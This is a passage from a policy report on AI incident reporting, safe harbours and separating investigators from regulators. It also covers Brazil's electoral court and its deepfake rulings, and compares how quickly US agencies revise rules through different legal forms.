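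Many countries do not require anyone to report serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, India, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China because they were studying jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer of their own. By the end of July 2026 they had found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents and confirmed 78 cases where such a provision was missing. Ten of the twenty had no reporting duty of their own, though two of those, France and Germany, come under EU law.

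Even the figure of 27 operative provisions overstates how much is required, because it includes recommendations as well as duties, and three of the provisions belong to a Brazilian bill that had been before the legislature for more than three years. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two came from the EU, and the third applied to generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no company that provides AI models had a binding duty to report serious incidents.

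Some governments route AI incidents through reporting systems that they built for other purposes, such as handling cyberattacks or financial crime. This saves time because the regulator already knows the firms and has a channel open to them. The drawback is that the original reporting criteria still apply, so a firm may not have to report serious harm from an AI system if it didn't involve leaked personal data, an interrupted service or a suspicious payment. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority addressed this by explicitly telling firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, which seems a sensible and easy fix.

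The most important omission for learning is that none of the 27 provisions requires firms to look for common causes across incidents. Some financial regulators already require this. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for comparing reports from different AI companies, either. If models from five developers all mishandled the same kind of medical question, each developer might see a few minor complaints, none serious enough to report, and nobody would see the pattern. NASA's analysts are much better placed to notice such patterns because they read reports from across the aviation industry.

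None of the twenty jurisdictions requires near misses to be reported, and neither does NHTSA's order. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines a near miss but leaves the provider to judge whether it seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. South Korea's guidelines for financial firms are stricter, calling for a report whenever an AI incident that could threaten the wider system may be about to occur, but they are voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

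### When a candid report becomes evidence

A company that honestly explains how its product hurt somebody may be creating evidence that can be used against it in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents, and a detailed account of a failure and its causes is what they are looking for. McGregor thinks this largely explains why companies have not shared their incidents as he hoped when he started the database. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other suits awaiting the result. Companies still record complaints and bugs, but they tend to avoid calling them harms or incidents.

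Regulators usually encourage reporting through safe harbours, which protect people who report incidents. NASA told the US government in its 2025 filing that removing these protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data". NASA has an interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim, but pilots would very probably report fewer of their own mistakes if the FAA could see their names.

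Aviation's protections would not transfer easily to AI companies, though. The FAA's waiver covers fines and suspensions, which the agency itself imposes. The companies McGregor describes fear private lawsuits, which a regulator's leniency wouldn't prevent. A legislature could stop courts from using incident reports as evidence, but injured people might then struggle to prove their cases. One compromise, based on aviation, is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The FAA can't use what a pilot told NASA, but it can establish the same facts in other ways. A law for AI could likewise keep the report out of court and leave the underlying logs available.

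Anonymity is also harder to offer to AI companies. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting the name and a few details, because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so anyone in the field could probably guess which one had written a technical account of a failure. Reports from the companies' employees may be a better parallel, since NASA's reports also come from individuals. An engineer who saw a test go wrong might tell an outside body things that the company's lawyers would remove from an official report.

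A safe harbour also has to be predictable, and the FAA's has not always been. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a pilot whose conduct was not deliberate but, on appeal, did not count as inadvertent either, so the waiver did not apply. An AI company could be in the same position if it knowingly ran a risky test and the model then did something nobody intended.

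Leniency could also let careless people off too lightly. The FAA limits this risk by excluding crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and recent offenders, and it can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. Because accidents are excluded, the protection mostly covers events in which nobody got hurt. That looks like a reasonable trade-off, because near misses are the events an authority is least likely to hear about otherwise.

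Governments sometimes confuse leniency towards those who report with leniency towards those who don't. Of the 27 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. In most places this looks like an oversight, and only India treated it as a deliberate choice. Its guidelines propose a national incident database where people can report without fear of a penalty. But a regulator can be lenient about what a report reveals and still fine a company for not reporting. The FAA's waiver works a little like this, since a pilot who doesn't report loses the protection.

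Safe harbours can also protect outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for independent evaluators, who may otherwise risk legal trouble for probing a company's model. New York's new law on frontier AI gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes infrastructure to make reporting there easier, along with strong standards on conflicts of interest.

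McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, where the legal fight is easiest, and broaden the scope once they have the staff and experience. Governments and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that everyone benefits. This approach would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model didn't break into any system in that case.

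### Why the investigator and the regulator are separate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents, including the crash of Flight 514. It is separate from the FAA and NHTSA, and it can only recommend that they change their rules. The separation is imperfect, since the NTSB also decided the appeal over the pilot's waiver. The main argument for separating them is that a regulator investigating an accident may have to conclude that a rule it wrote or a machine it approved helped cause the accident, and it will be tempted to find some other explanation.

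The NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, shows the benefit of investigations. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, described the findings in comments to NHTSA. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed them to transmit information about crashes. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a death in Philadelphia after a month, when the NTSB's investigators contacted it.

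NHTSA's deadline could not help in either case, because it is counted from when the company learns of the crash. Analysts reading crash reports would have had trouble discovering this weakness, since companies can't report crashes they don't yet know about. Finding it required starting from the crash and working back to what the manufacturer knew.

What happened next shows how separating investigation from regulation can delay a better rule. The NTSB's report is dated 31 March 2026. On 4 May Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make any company that can receive data from its cars responsible for identifying and reporting crashes. Later that month NHTSA announced that it would keep its definition of notice unchanged. It pointed out that the definition already covers information from any source and in any form, but this doesn't meet the objection, because a company still has no duty to look for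 the information. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it said that the public might be able to comment on the order's scope then. The NTSB's diagnosis may therefore lead to a better rule eventually, but only after a second procedure and a second round of persuasion.

If NHTSA had done the investigation itself, it could have amended the order without having to persuade another agency. But it might also have missed the problem, or decided that only Ford was at fault. Rules can still change quickly when the investigator and the regulator are separate. In the sesame case, ministers published new regulations within a year of the coroner's report, and the FAA set up its reporting programme within five months of the Dulles crash. In both cases the authority with the power to act accepted that its own system had a gap. NHTSA, by contrast, believes its order already strikes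 the right balance, and the investigator can only recommend that it change the order.

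## One body that runs, judges and makes rules: Brazil's electoral court

At some regulators, the people who see a problem can change the rule themselves, so they don't depend on an outside investigator's recommendations. A body has *combined powers* if it runs an activity, judges disputes about it and makes the binding rules for it. If one office had held combined powers in the sesame case, it would have inspected Pret's kitchen, held the inquest and rewritten the labelling regulations.

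Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises the national vote, judges disputes about it and issues resolutions that bind candidates, parties and internet platforms. In 2022 and again in 2026, it changed its rules on online content in the middle of a campaign, which few regulators could do.

### Why somebody has to complete the law

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu set out the theory behind such powers in *Incomplete Law* (2003). They argue that all law is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't specify every harmful act in advance, because legislators write it for many people over many years and can't foresee every case. A statute may broadly forbid an outcome, such as an unfair election, and leave people unsure which acts count. Or it may list the forbidden acts precisely and miss some, as British labelling law missed food packed on the premises.

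Somebody then has to decide what the law requires in cases nobody foresaw. Pistor and Xu call this residual lawmaking power. Legislators can keep it, but they are slow to amend statutes. Courts can hold it, but they must wait until somebody brings a case, usually after the harm. A regulator can act on its own initiative and write a rule for everyone before the next harm. Pistor and Xu favour a regulator where the possible harm is large and the harmful acts are regular enough to describe beforehand. If the acts are hard to describe, a regulator will probably forbid a lot of harmless behaviour too.

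This is an argument for letting one body both make rules and enforce them. Adding adjudication and administration helps mostly by giving that body more information. Disputes bring a steady supply of cases in which each side points out facts the other would rather leave out, and the people who run an activity notice which rules fail in practice. A body with all these powers doesn't have to report a problem to another authority and persuade it to act, so combining them should shorten the lag between understanding a problem and changing the rule. It does much less to shorten the time needed to detect the problem or find its cause.

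Elections meet Pistor and Xu's first condition, since a false rumour on the eve of a vote can do irreversible harm. They meet the second poorly, because although a rule can describe a missing label exactly, whether a claim about voting is false depends on the facts of each case.

### A court that also runs the vote

*Tribunal Superior Eleitoral responsivo?* (Bogéa and Sá e Silva, 2025) traces the design to 1932, when Brazil created electoral courts to settle disputes between local oligarchies, which routinely involved fraud. Many other countries have since given the running of elections to an independent commission, but in Brazil judges run the elections, settle the disputes and make the rules. Three of the TSE's seven judges, including its president and vice-president, also sit on the Supreme Court. Two come from another high court, and Brazil's president picks the other two from a list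 of lawyers that the Supreme Court draws up.

Brazil's Congress has tried for a decade to pass a comprehensive law on social media and failed (Martins 2026: *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?*). The electoral court (TSE) has filled part of that gap with its resolutions, but only for elections.

### From a false broadcast to a faster procedure

On 7 October 2018, while Brazilians were voting, congressman Fernando Francischini falsely claimed in a live broadcast that two voting machines were refusing votes for Jair Bolsonaro, who went on to win the presidency. More than 70,000 people watched. A regional court dismissed the case against Francischini, partly because it held that social networks were not a "means of communication" under the electoral statute. In October 2021 the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) reversed that decision by six votes to one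 and removed him from the state assembly seat he had won. It reasoned that the statute's term was open and could include the internet. The Supreme Court later agreed.

Here a court completed an incomplete law by deciding a case, which took three years. The decision also gave the TSE a precedent for the next general election, in which Bolsonaro sought a second term and repeatedly alleged, without evidence, that the voting machines were rigged. The first round was on 2 October 2022, with a runoff due on 30 October. On 20 October the TSE adopted Resolution 23.714, which its president, Alexandre de Moraes, had proposed.

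The resolution banned people from spreading claims about voting or counting that they knew to be false, or that they had taken badly out of context. The court could order a platform to remove such a post and could impose a fine. According to Bogéa and Sá e Silva, this largely repeated the Francischini precedent. The procedure was new. If the full court ruled that a video about machines deleting votes was false, and a thousand accounts then reposted it, Article 3 allowed the court's president to extend the ruling to every identical copy without another vote. Article 4 allowed the court to suspend accounts that systematically produced disinformation about the election. Article 5 allowed it to cut off access for up to 24 hours to platforms that repeatedly disobeyed.

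By 29 October the TSE's president had ordered 153 posts removed. Bogéa and Sá e Silva think the removals probably also made people more aware that such claims were illegal, but they concede there is no conclusive evidence of this and no precise record of what the resolution achieved.

The court needed three years to establish that the conduct was illegal, but it later wrote a quicker procedure within three weeks of the first round.

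### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Brazil's prosecutor-general challenged the resolution the next day, in case ADI 7261. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022*, the prosecutor-general argued that only Congress could create new prohibitions and penalties, and that the fines were higher than any federal law allowed. The prosecutor-general also argued that the ban could catch legitimate criticism, that account suspension could work as prior restraint (stopping people from speaking instead of holding them responsible afterwards), and that Article 3 gave one judge a power that normally belongs to the whole bench.

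The Supreme Court left the resolution in force for the runoff and upheld all of it in December 2023. Edson Fachin, the justice who wrote the leading opinion, held that the constitution makes the electoral courts responsible for regulating campaign advertising and protecting the integrity of elections. His practical argument was that, in the last days of a campaign, the delay between somebody discovering a falsehood and a platform removing it can be enough to affect the result. The bills before Congress didn't change this, because a court can't apply a law that hasn't been passed. Fachin also denied that the resolution amounted to censorship, since judges acted only after publication and only during the election period. He added that it targeted accounts and channels and did not authorise the suspension of internet providers or messaging services. That describes Article 4 better than Article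 5, which lets the court block a whole platform for a day.

Justice André Mendonça agreed with most of this but voted to strike down Articles 4 and 5. He argued that a court should judge conduct, not the person. Removing a false post leaves the author free to say other things, but suspending the account also silences anything true or harmless the author would have said next. Blocking a platform does the same to everyone who uses it. Mendonça also thought that if the TSE could define fake news this broadly, Congress would have little left to legislate about.

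His distinction between posts and accounts seems right, and applying it would have slowed the court only slightly. The 153 removals relied on the ban and on the power to extend rulings, both of which he accepted.

The Supreme Court is an imperfect check on the TSE because the two courts share judges. Moraes proposed the resolution as president of the TSE and voted to uphold it as a member of the Supreme Court. Bogéa and Sá e Silva acknowledge that this overlap makes the courts tend to agree. But the Supreme Court has overruled the TSE before, when it struck down a resolution that set the number of seats for each state's delegation in the 2014 election. It has also held that if electoral judges change their case law during a campaign, the change applies only from the next election.

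### The rules on AI

The TSE added rules on AI before the 2024 municipal elections that required campaigns to disclose synthetic content and banned deepfakes that helped or harmed a candidate. The court's resolution defines a deepfake as any synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The ban applies even if the person consents.

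Before the 2026 revision, Coura, Liz and Gomes argued in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that this definition made the rules treat similar cases inconsistently. The court had distinguished deepfakes, originally made by altering a real video, from other AI-generated content, which campaigns could use if they labelled it. By then a generative model could produce the same fake without an original video, so the distinction no longer meant much.

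The TSE opened public hearings on its 2026 rules on 3 February and approved the AI rules on 2 March. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously banned posts with altered images or voices of candidates and public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. They also barred AI providers from suggesting whom to vote for, even if a user asks. The hearings had some influence. According to Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, several civil society organisations had suggested one of the new rules, a ban on covertly paying people to post political content. The judges left the distinction between deepfakes and labelled AI content unclear.

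The problem surfaced on 25 July, at the party convention that launched Flávio Bolsonaro's presidential campaign. His father, Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest after his conviction for an attempted coup and was barred from communicating with the public, but he appeared at the convention as an AI-generated avatar. The avatar told the audience that it was a simulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*). The coalition of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained that this was still illegal synthetic content. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign replied that a clearly labelled simulation deceives nobody.

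The court ruled on 1 September, 38 days after the convention. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026) reports that the judges set three criteria for an illegal deepfake. The content must be synthetic, be realistic enough to confuse a voter, and create or alter somebody's image and voice. Stylised avatars and caricatures don't count. The ban applies only to campaign advertising. The judges found no violation, by four votes to three, because the convention took place before the campaign officially began.

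The three dissenters replied that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it became unlawful when the party streamed it live on social media. One of them, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, rejected the realism test and wanted to ban any synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidate. Floriano de Azevedo Marques said the existing resolution banned deepfakes broadly.

The court acted quickly, and it learned that its definition did not say how to treat a fake openly presented as one. The judges ruled that a fake must be capable of confusing voters to be illegal, but they did not say whether a lifelike avatar with a clear label can do that, because the majority decided the case on its timing. The ruling also narrowed a rule that the court had revised six months earlier after public hearings, and this time the court heard only the parties to one dispute. If Azevedo Marques read the old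 rule correctly, four judges loosened it in the middle of an election.

### Plans from the platforms

Most of the court's rules restrict what people may post. The March 2026 revision also required large platforms to submit compliance plans for handling disinformation, networks of fake accounts and AI-generated political content. Martins describes this as a move from reacting to falsehoods towards preventing them.

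The requirement had little effect until late July, when a decree specified what the plans had to contain and gave platforms until 16 August to submit them. The decree covered platforms with more than five million users in Brazil, except email and online meeting services. They had to describe how they process court orders and identify risks. Providers of generative AI also had to explain how they stop their systems from favouring a candidate or producing sexual images of one. A platform that missed the deadline could lose the right to run political advertisements, or come under direct supervision, in which the TSE would order it to hand over data. Part of each plan is public, which gives researchers more information than they had in 2024, when the transparency rules required only a library of political advertisements.

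The court may learn more from the plans than from another ban. A court judging disputes sees only the posts that somebody complains about, while a plan with figures could show how many posts a platform removed and how many it missed. But Martins quotes the communications scholar Tatiana Dourado, who doubts whether the TSE has the capacity to follow each plan. The platforms had also shrunk their moderation teams and had less than three weeks to write the plans.

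### What happened in October 2026

The first round took place on 4 October. Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president since May, called it normal, and the court's alert system recorded a marked fall in complaints about the integrity of the vote, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE destaca normalidade no 1º turno e redução das denúncias de desinformação* (2026). He said the plan with the platforms had worked, according to Maia's *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações* (2026).

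A less flattering explanation for the calm is that the first-round results favoured the right, so people who had been ready to allege fraud had no reason to. Amorim (2026), in *Após o 1º turno, nem um pio sobre a confiabilidade das urnas*, observes that posts questioning the voting system grew in the final stretch of the campaign and disappeared after those results. When Lula won the runoff on 25 October, Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would ask for the vote to be annulled, according to Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*.

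The lawsuit figures also cast doubt on the court's account. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital advertising by 1 October, compared with about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Their share of all election cases rose from 4.1 to 11.4 per cent. This is consistent with the fall in complaints, because most of the lawsuits were about irregular campaign advertising, while the complaints were about the voting process. The rise in lawsuits doesn't prove that campaigns behaved worse, because more rules give rival campaigns more to sue about, and a court known for acting quickly attracts cases.

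Labelling is a more direct test because the rule is simple and outsiders can check compliance. The fact-checking organisation Lupa found 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and the eve of the runoff, and 54 per cent had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). Nobody knows how many more Lupa missed, or how many campaigns gave up on deepfakes because of the ban. Still, the TSE had required labels since 2024, and two and a half years later most of the posts Lupa found didn't have them, which suggests that the court can change a rule faster than it can get people to follow it.

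### Perhaps it is the calendar

Brazil votes every two years, alternating between general and municipal elections, and the court adapts its rules each time. The TSE cites Article 105 of the 1997 elections law as one source of its power to make the March 2026 rules. That article requires the court to issue its rules by 5 March of an election year, after hearing the political parties. Any regulator with a deadline like this would revise its rules often, whether or not it also ran the activity and judged disputes about it.

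The routine is not especially fast, because problems tend to surface during campaigns, and one that appears in an October vote must wait about 17 months for the next March revision. The court acted much faster with Resolution 23.714 and the avatar ruling because it made both outside the routine. But a comparison of four episodes suggests that the date of the next vote may explain the timing of those decisions too.

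| Event | Court's response | Lag | Time left before the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francischini's broadcast, October 2018 | Judgment, October 2021 | 3 years | 11 months |
| Deepfake in the race for mayor of Fortaleza, 2024 | Judgment, May 2026 | Over 18 months | 5 months |
| False claims in the 2022 campaign | Resolution 23.714, October 2022 | 18 days from the first round | 10 days |
| Bolsonaro avatar, July 2026 | Ruling, September 2026 | 38 days | 33 days |

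A single TSE judge ruled on the Fortaleza case after a regional court's decision, and the full TSE (2026) then unanimously rejected a candidate's appeal on 8 May. The court had the same combined powers in all four episodes, but it was slow when no vote was near and very fast when one was, so the powers alone can't explain its speed. Four episodes don't prove much, and the two slow ones were appeals against lower courts' decisions, and such appeals take time anywhere.

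The most plausible explanation is that the calendar gave the court a reason to hurry and its combined powers let it do so. A ministry facing the same runoff would have been as rushed, but it would have had ten days to get a decree past its lawyers and then persuade judges to apply it. Separating the two causes properly would require comparing Brazil with a country that votes as often but divides these powers between institutions. The calendar may be more useful to other regulators as a model, because a legislature can require rules to be revised by a set date without giving anyone new powers.

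### The case against the court

Brazilian critics accused the TSE of making law long before it dealt with disinformation. Bogéa and Sá e Silva, who mostly defend the court, quote the political scientist Vitor Marchetti on its "will" to legislate through creative readings of the statutes. A legislature that debates a bill on fake news for years without passing it may simply disagree with the bill. In that case, a court that adopts similar rules is overruling the legislature more than filling a gap, which weakens the usual defence that Congress left one. Article 105 also supports the critics' objection, since it forbids the TSE to restrict rights or create penalties beyond those in the statute.

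Because the TSE combines these powers, its ban on false claims about voting covers criticism of the machines it runs, and it decides which criticism is false. No evidence supports Bolsonaro's claims of fraud. But if a machine did miscount in some future election, a poll worker who noticed would have to make the accusation in public, knowing that the machine's operator would judge it. The rule covers only claims that people know to be false or take badly out of context, but a worried poll worker may not want to rely on that. NASA collects pilots' reports because pilots wouldn't trust the agency that could punish them. By the same reasoning, the TSE's rule could make the court slower to learn of its own mistakes. Outside inspection reduces this danger, and the court has invited international observers since 2022. It also runs a permanent programme against disinformation.

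Critics still complain of prior restraint. *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reports that just before the 2026 runoff, the TSE barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of about US$20,000 for each post. This was milder than suspending their accounts, since they could still post. But they had to guess what the judges would consider false, and a cautious person facing that fine would also keep quiet about things that are true. Platforms face the same incentive. Andressa Michelotti, a political scientist whom Martins interviewed, worries that companies with few moderators will find it easier to remove posts than to defend them.

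Another concern is how much power the court's president holds. In 2022 this worried mainly Bolsonaro's supporters, because Moraes held the post. By 2026 the president was Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court. In May he changed a rule so that he and the vice-president, Mendonça, another Bolsonaro appointee, would lead on cases about political advertising. In June he granted a request from Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign to suppress a poll that showed its candidate losing support, and in September he wrote the winning opinion on the avatar. None of this proves bias. Mendonça had objected to broad powers over speech in 2023, when others held them, and two judges whom Bolsonaro hadn't put on the Supreme Court joined the avatar ruling. But people who welcome a fast court should ask whether they would still welcome it under a court president they distrust.

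These objections apply more strongly to some of the court's powers than to others. Removing exact copies of a post that the full bench has already judged saves a lot of time and adds little discretion. Suspending accounts and letting the president choose which cases to lead add a lot of discretion, and nobody has measured how much faster they make the court.

### American limits on combined powers

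The United States also has agencies with combined powers, but it bars an agency's prosecutors from helping to decide cases in formal adjudication. The Supreme Court went further in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had accused the fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court ruled six to three that anyone the SEC seeks to fine for securities fraud has a right to a jury, so the SEC must sue in an ordinary federal court. The dissenters objected that Congress had given many agencies similar powers and that the Court had long allowed it.

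An American AI regulator could still license developers, investigate incidents and write rules, but it would probably have to convince a jury before it could fine a company for deceiving its customers. It would learn only a little less as a result, because it would still gather the evidence and bring the case. But juries don't give reasons, so an agency that lost would find it harder to tell whether its rule or its evidence was at fault.

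*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns who controls such agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. By statute, a president may remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and the government asked the Court to overrule that precedent. The more powers an agency combines, the more this protection matters, because a president who can dismiss its members over policy can influence both its rules and its judgments.

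## The legal form of a new rule and the time each form takes

Brazil's electoral court could adopt Resolution 23.714 within three weeks of the first round partly because a resolution needs no vote in Congress. Any authority that finds a gap in its rules can act against one company, announce how it reads the existing law, publish advice, approve a code that an industry has written, issue a regulation, or ask legislators for a statute. Slower instruments usually bind more people, and more firmly.

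### Six forms, from quickest to slowest

An *order in a single case* can be quick because it applies a duty that already exists. American employers must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited a large retailer under this duty after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers to death (US Government Accountability Office, *Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). Other shops could take the citation as a warning, but it bound only that retailer and set no general rule on managing crowds.

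A *declaratory ruling* is an agency's statement of what existing law covers. *Guidance* is advice, such as the three US agencies' voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. An *industry code* is a set of rules that firms write for themselves, sometimes at a regulator's request. A *delegated regulation* comes from rulemaking, and a *statute* comes from legislation. American agencies mostly make regulations by *notice and comment*, publishing a draft, inviting public comments and then publishing a final version with legal force.

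| Form | Whom it binds | How to challenge it | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in a single case | The company or person it names | Appeal to a court or tribunal | Decide the next case differently, with reasons |
| Declaratory ruling | Everyone the existing law covers, if the courts agree with the reading | Ask a court to reject the reading | Issue a new ruling |
| Guidance | Nobody | Seldom possible, because it creates no duty | Rewrite it at any time |
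| Industry code | Firms that sign it, or members of the body that enforces it | Refuse to sign, or contest the regulator's approval | Get the industry, and often the regulator, to agree |
| Delegated regulation | Everyone within its scope | Ask a court to annul it as unauthorised or badly reasoned | Repeat most of the procedure |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Usually only on constitutional grounds | Pass another statute |

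The details differ between countries, and the ranking by speed has plenty of exceptions.

### Two agencies and one question about AI

In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to "save your vote" by skipping the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the calls, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024). On 8 February the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that applied to all callers. A 1991 statute already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the ruling confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling took effect the same day, 17 days after Reuters reported the fake call.

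That figure makes the FCC look faster than it was, because much of the work came before the incident. According to the FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the agency had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and had already suggested that the statute covered voice cloning. On 16 January, twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to confirm this, and no commenter disagreed. The ruling came 12 weeks after the inquiry opened. The fake call probably made the FCC finish sooner, but it did little to change the agency's view of the law.

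The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, took much longer over a similar question. In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to make rules on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported that the commissioners split three to three on 22 June, so the petition did not advance. Public Citizen submitted a new petition on 13 July, which received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024, 14 months after the second petition, the commission voted not to open a rulemaking and issued an interpretive rule instead, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). In it, the commission explained that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses.

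The FCC and the FEC issued the same kind of document, a statement that an old law covers new technology, so legal form can't explain why the FCC took 12 weeks and the FEC took 14 months. The FCC had a statute whose wording fitted the problem and commissioners who agreed. The FEC's chairman gave reasons for refusing to make a rule, including unclear legal authority, a lack of technical expertise and constitutional concerns about restricting speech.

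An interpretation also can't extend a law beyond its terms. The FEC's statute bars candidates and their agents from impersonating a rival in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. An independent activist who fakes a candidate's voice without asking for donations seems to fall outside both bans, and only Congress could extend them.

### What American courts now do with an agency's reading

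Until June 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, it ruled that district courts hearing private lawsuits under the robocall statute don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of it, as Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clarifies District Courts' Independence from FCC's TCPA Interpretations* explains.

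Previously, anyone who objected to an FCC order had 60 days to ask a court of appeals to review it. After that, courts had long treated the order's interpretation of the statute as settled, according to *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, an article by another law firm, Manatt. Now a company sued years later can still argue that the FCC was wrong. The judge must find the "best reading" of the statute and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, summarises the test.

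The ruling on AI voices would probably survive a court challenge, because a federal appeals court described artificial voices in similar terms in 2023. An agency that stretched an old statute further would take a bigger risk. Declaratory rulings are still quick, but companies can rely on them less, and a rule prevents little harm if half the courts reject it.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly delegate a decision to an agency. A statute that tells a regulator to define "serious incident" is therefore much safer in court than one that uses the phrase and leaves the regulator to interpret it. American legislators who want the definition to be quick to revise have to write that power into the Act.

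### Thirty-five days after a market crash

On 6 May 2010 the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within a very short time. The markets had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, but these were tied to the Dow Jones index, and the fall was not broad enough to trigger them. Some exchanges slowed or stopped trading in particular shares while others kept trading them, sometimes at much lower prices.

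Staff at the SEC, the financial markets regulator, asked the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to propose a remedy. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) announced that it had approved one. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 index moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange would stop trading it for five minutes. The exchanges could start applying the rule the next day.

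This was an industry code with legal force. It was quick to make because the exchanges that wrote it knew their own systems, it covered only about 500 companies at first, and it was temporary. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains that the rules would lapse on 10 December unless the exchanges and FINRA filed for an extension or permanent approval. The expiry date made it easier for the SEC to accept a rough first version.

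The SEC also approved the circuit breakers 112 days before its staff and their counterparts at the futures regulator published their findings on the crash, on 30 September. Waiting for those findings would have left the market exposed all summer, and a uniform pause limits the damage from a sudden fall whatever its cause. But the June rule did little to address what caused the crash. Regulators can copy this approach only where they have a measure that works even when the cause is unknown.

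A more refined system, which bars exchanges from trading a share outside a band around its recent price, took almost three years. The exchanges filed the plan in April 2011, the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, and it began operating in April 2013. Turbulent trading on 24 August 2015 showed that a share could resume trading at an inaccurate price and promptly stop again. The exchanges put a correction into effect in November 2017, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

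The same regulator, working with the same industry through much the same legal form, took 35 days in 2010 and about 27 months after 2015. The later repair was harder because the exchanges also had to coordinate changes to the auctions that restart trading. They also faced no emergency on the scale of the 2010 crash.

### How slow is ordinary rulemaking?

OSHA is the usual example of slow rulemaking. GAO examined the 58 significant workplace standards that the agency finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. A standard on silica, a dust that damages the lungs, was begun in 1997 and still unfinished when GAO reported in 2012. Officials and outside experts blamed added procedures, changing priorities and strict review by the courts for the delays.

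Many American legal scholars think that rulemaking in general has gone this way, and they call the problem *ossification*. They argue that Congress, the White House and the courts have each added requirements since the 1970s, until agencies can no longer issue the rules they need in a reasonable time. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) adds that well-funded companies use the comment period to prepare lawsuits against the final rule. The paper gives four years as the average time for notice-and-comment rulemaking, a figure from an earlier GAO study of 16 rules that took from about one year to nearly 14.

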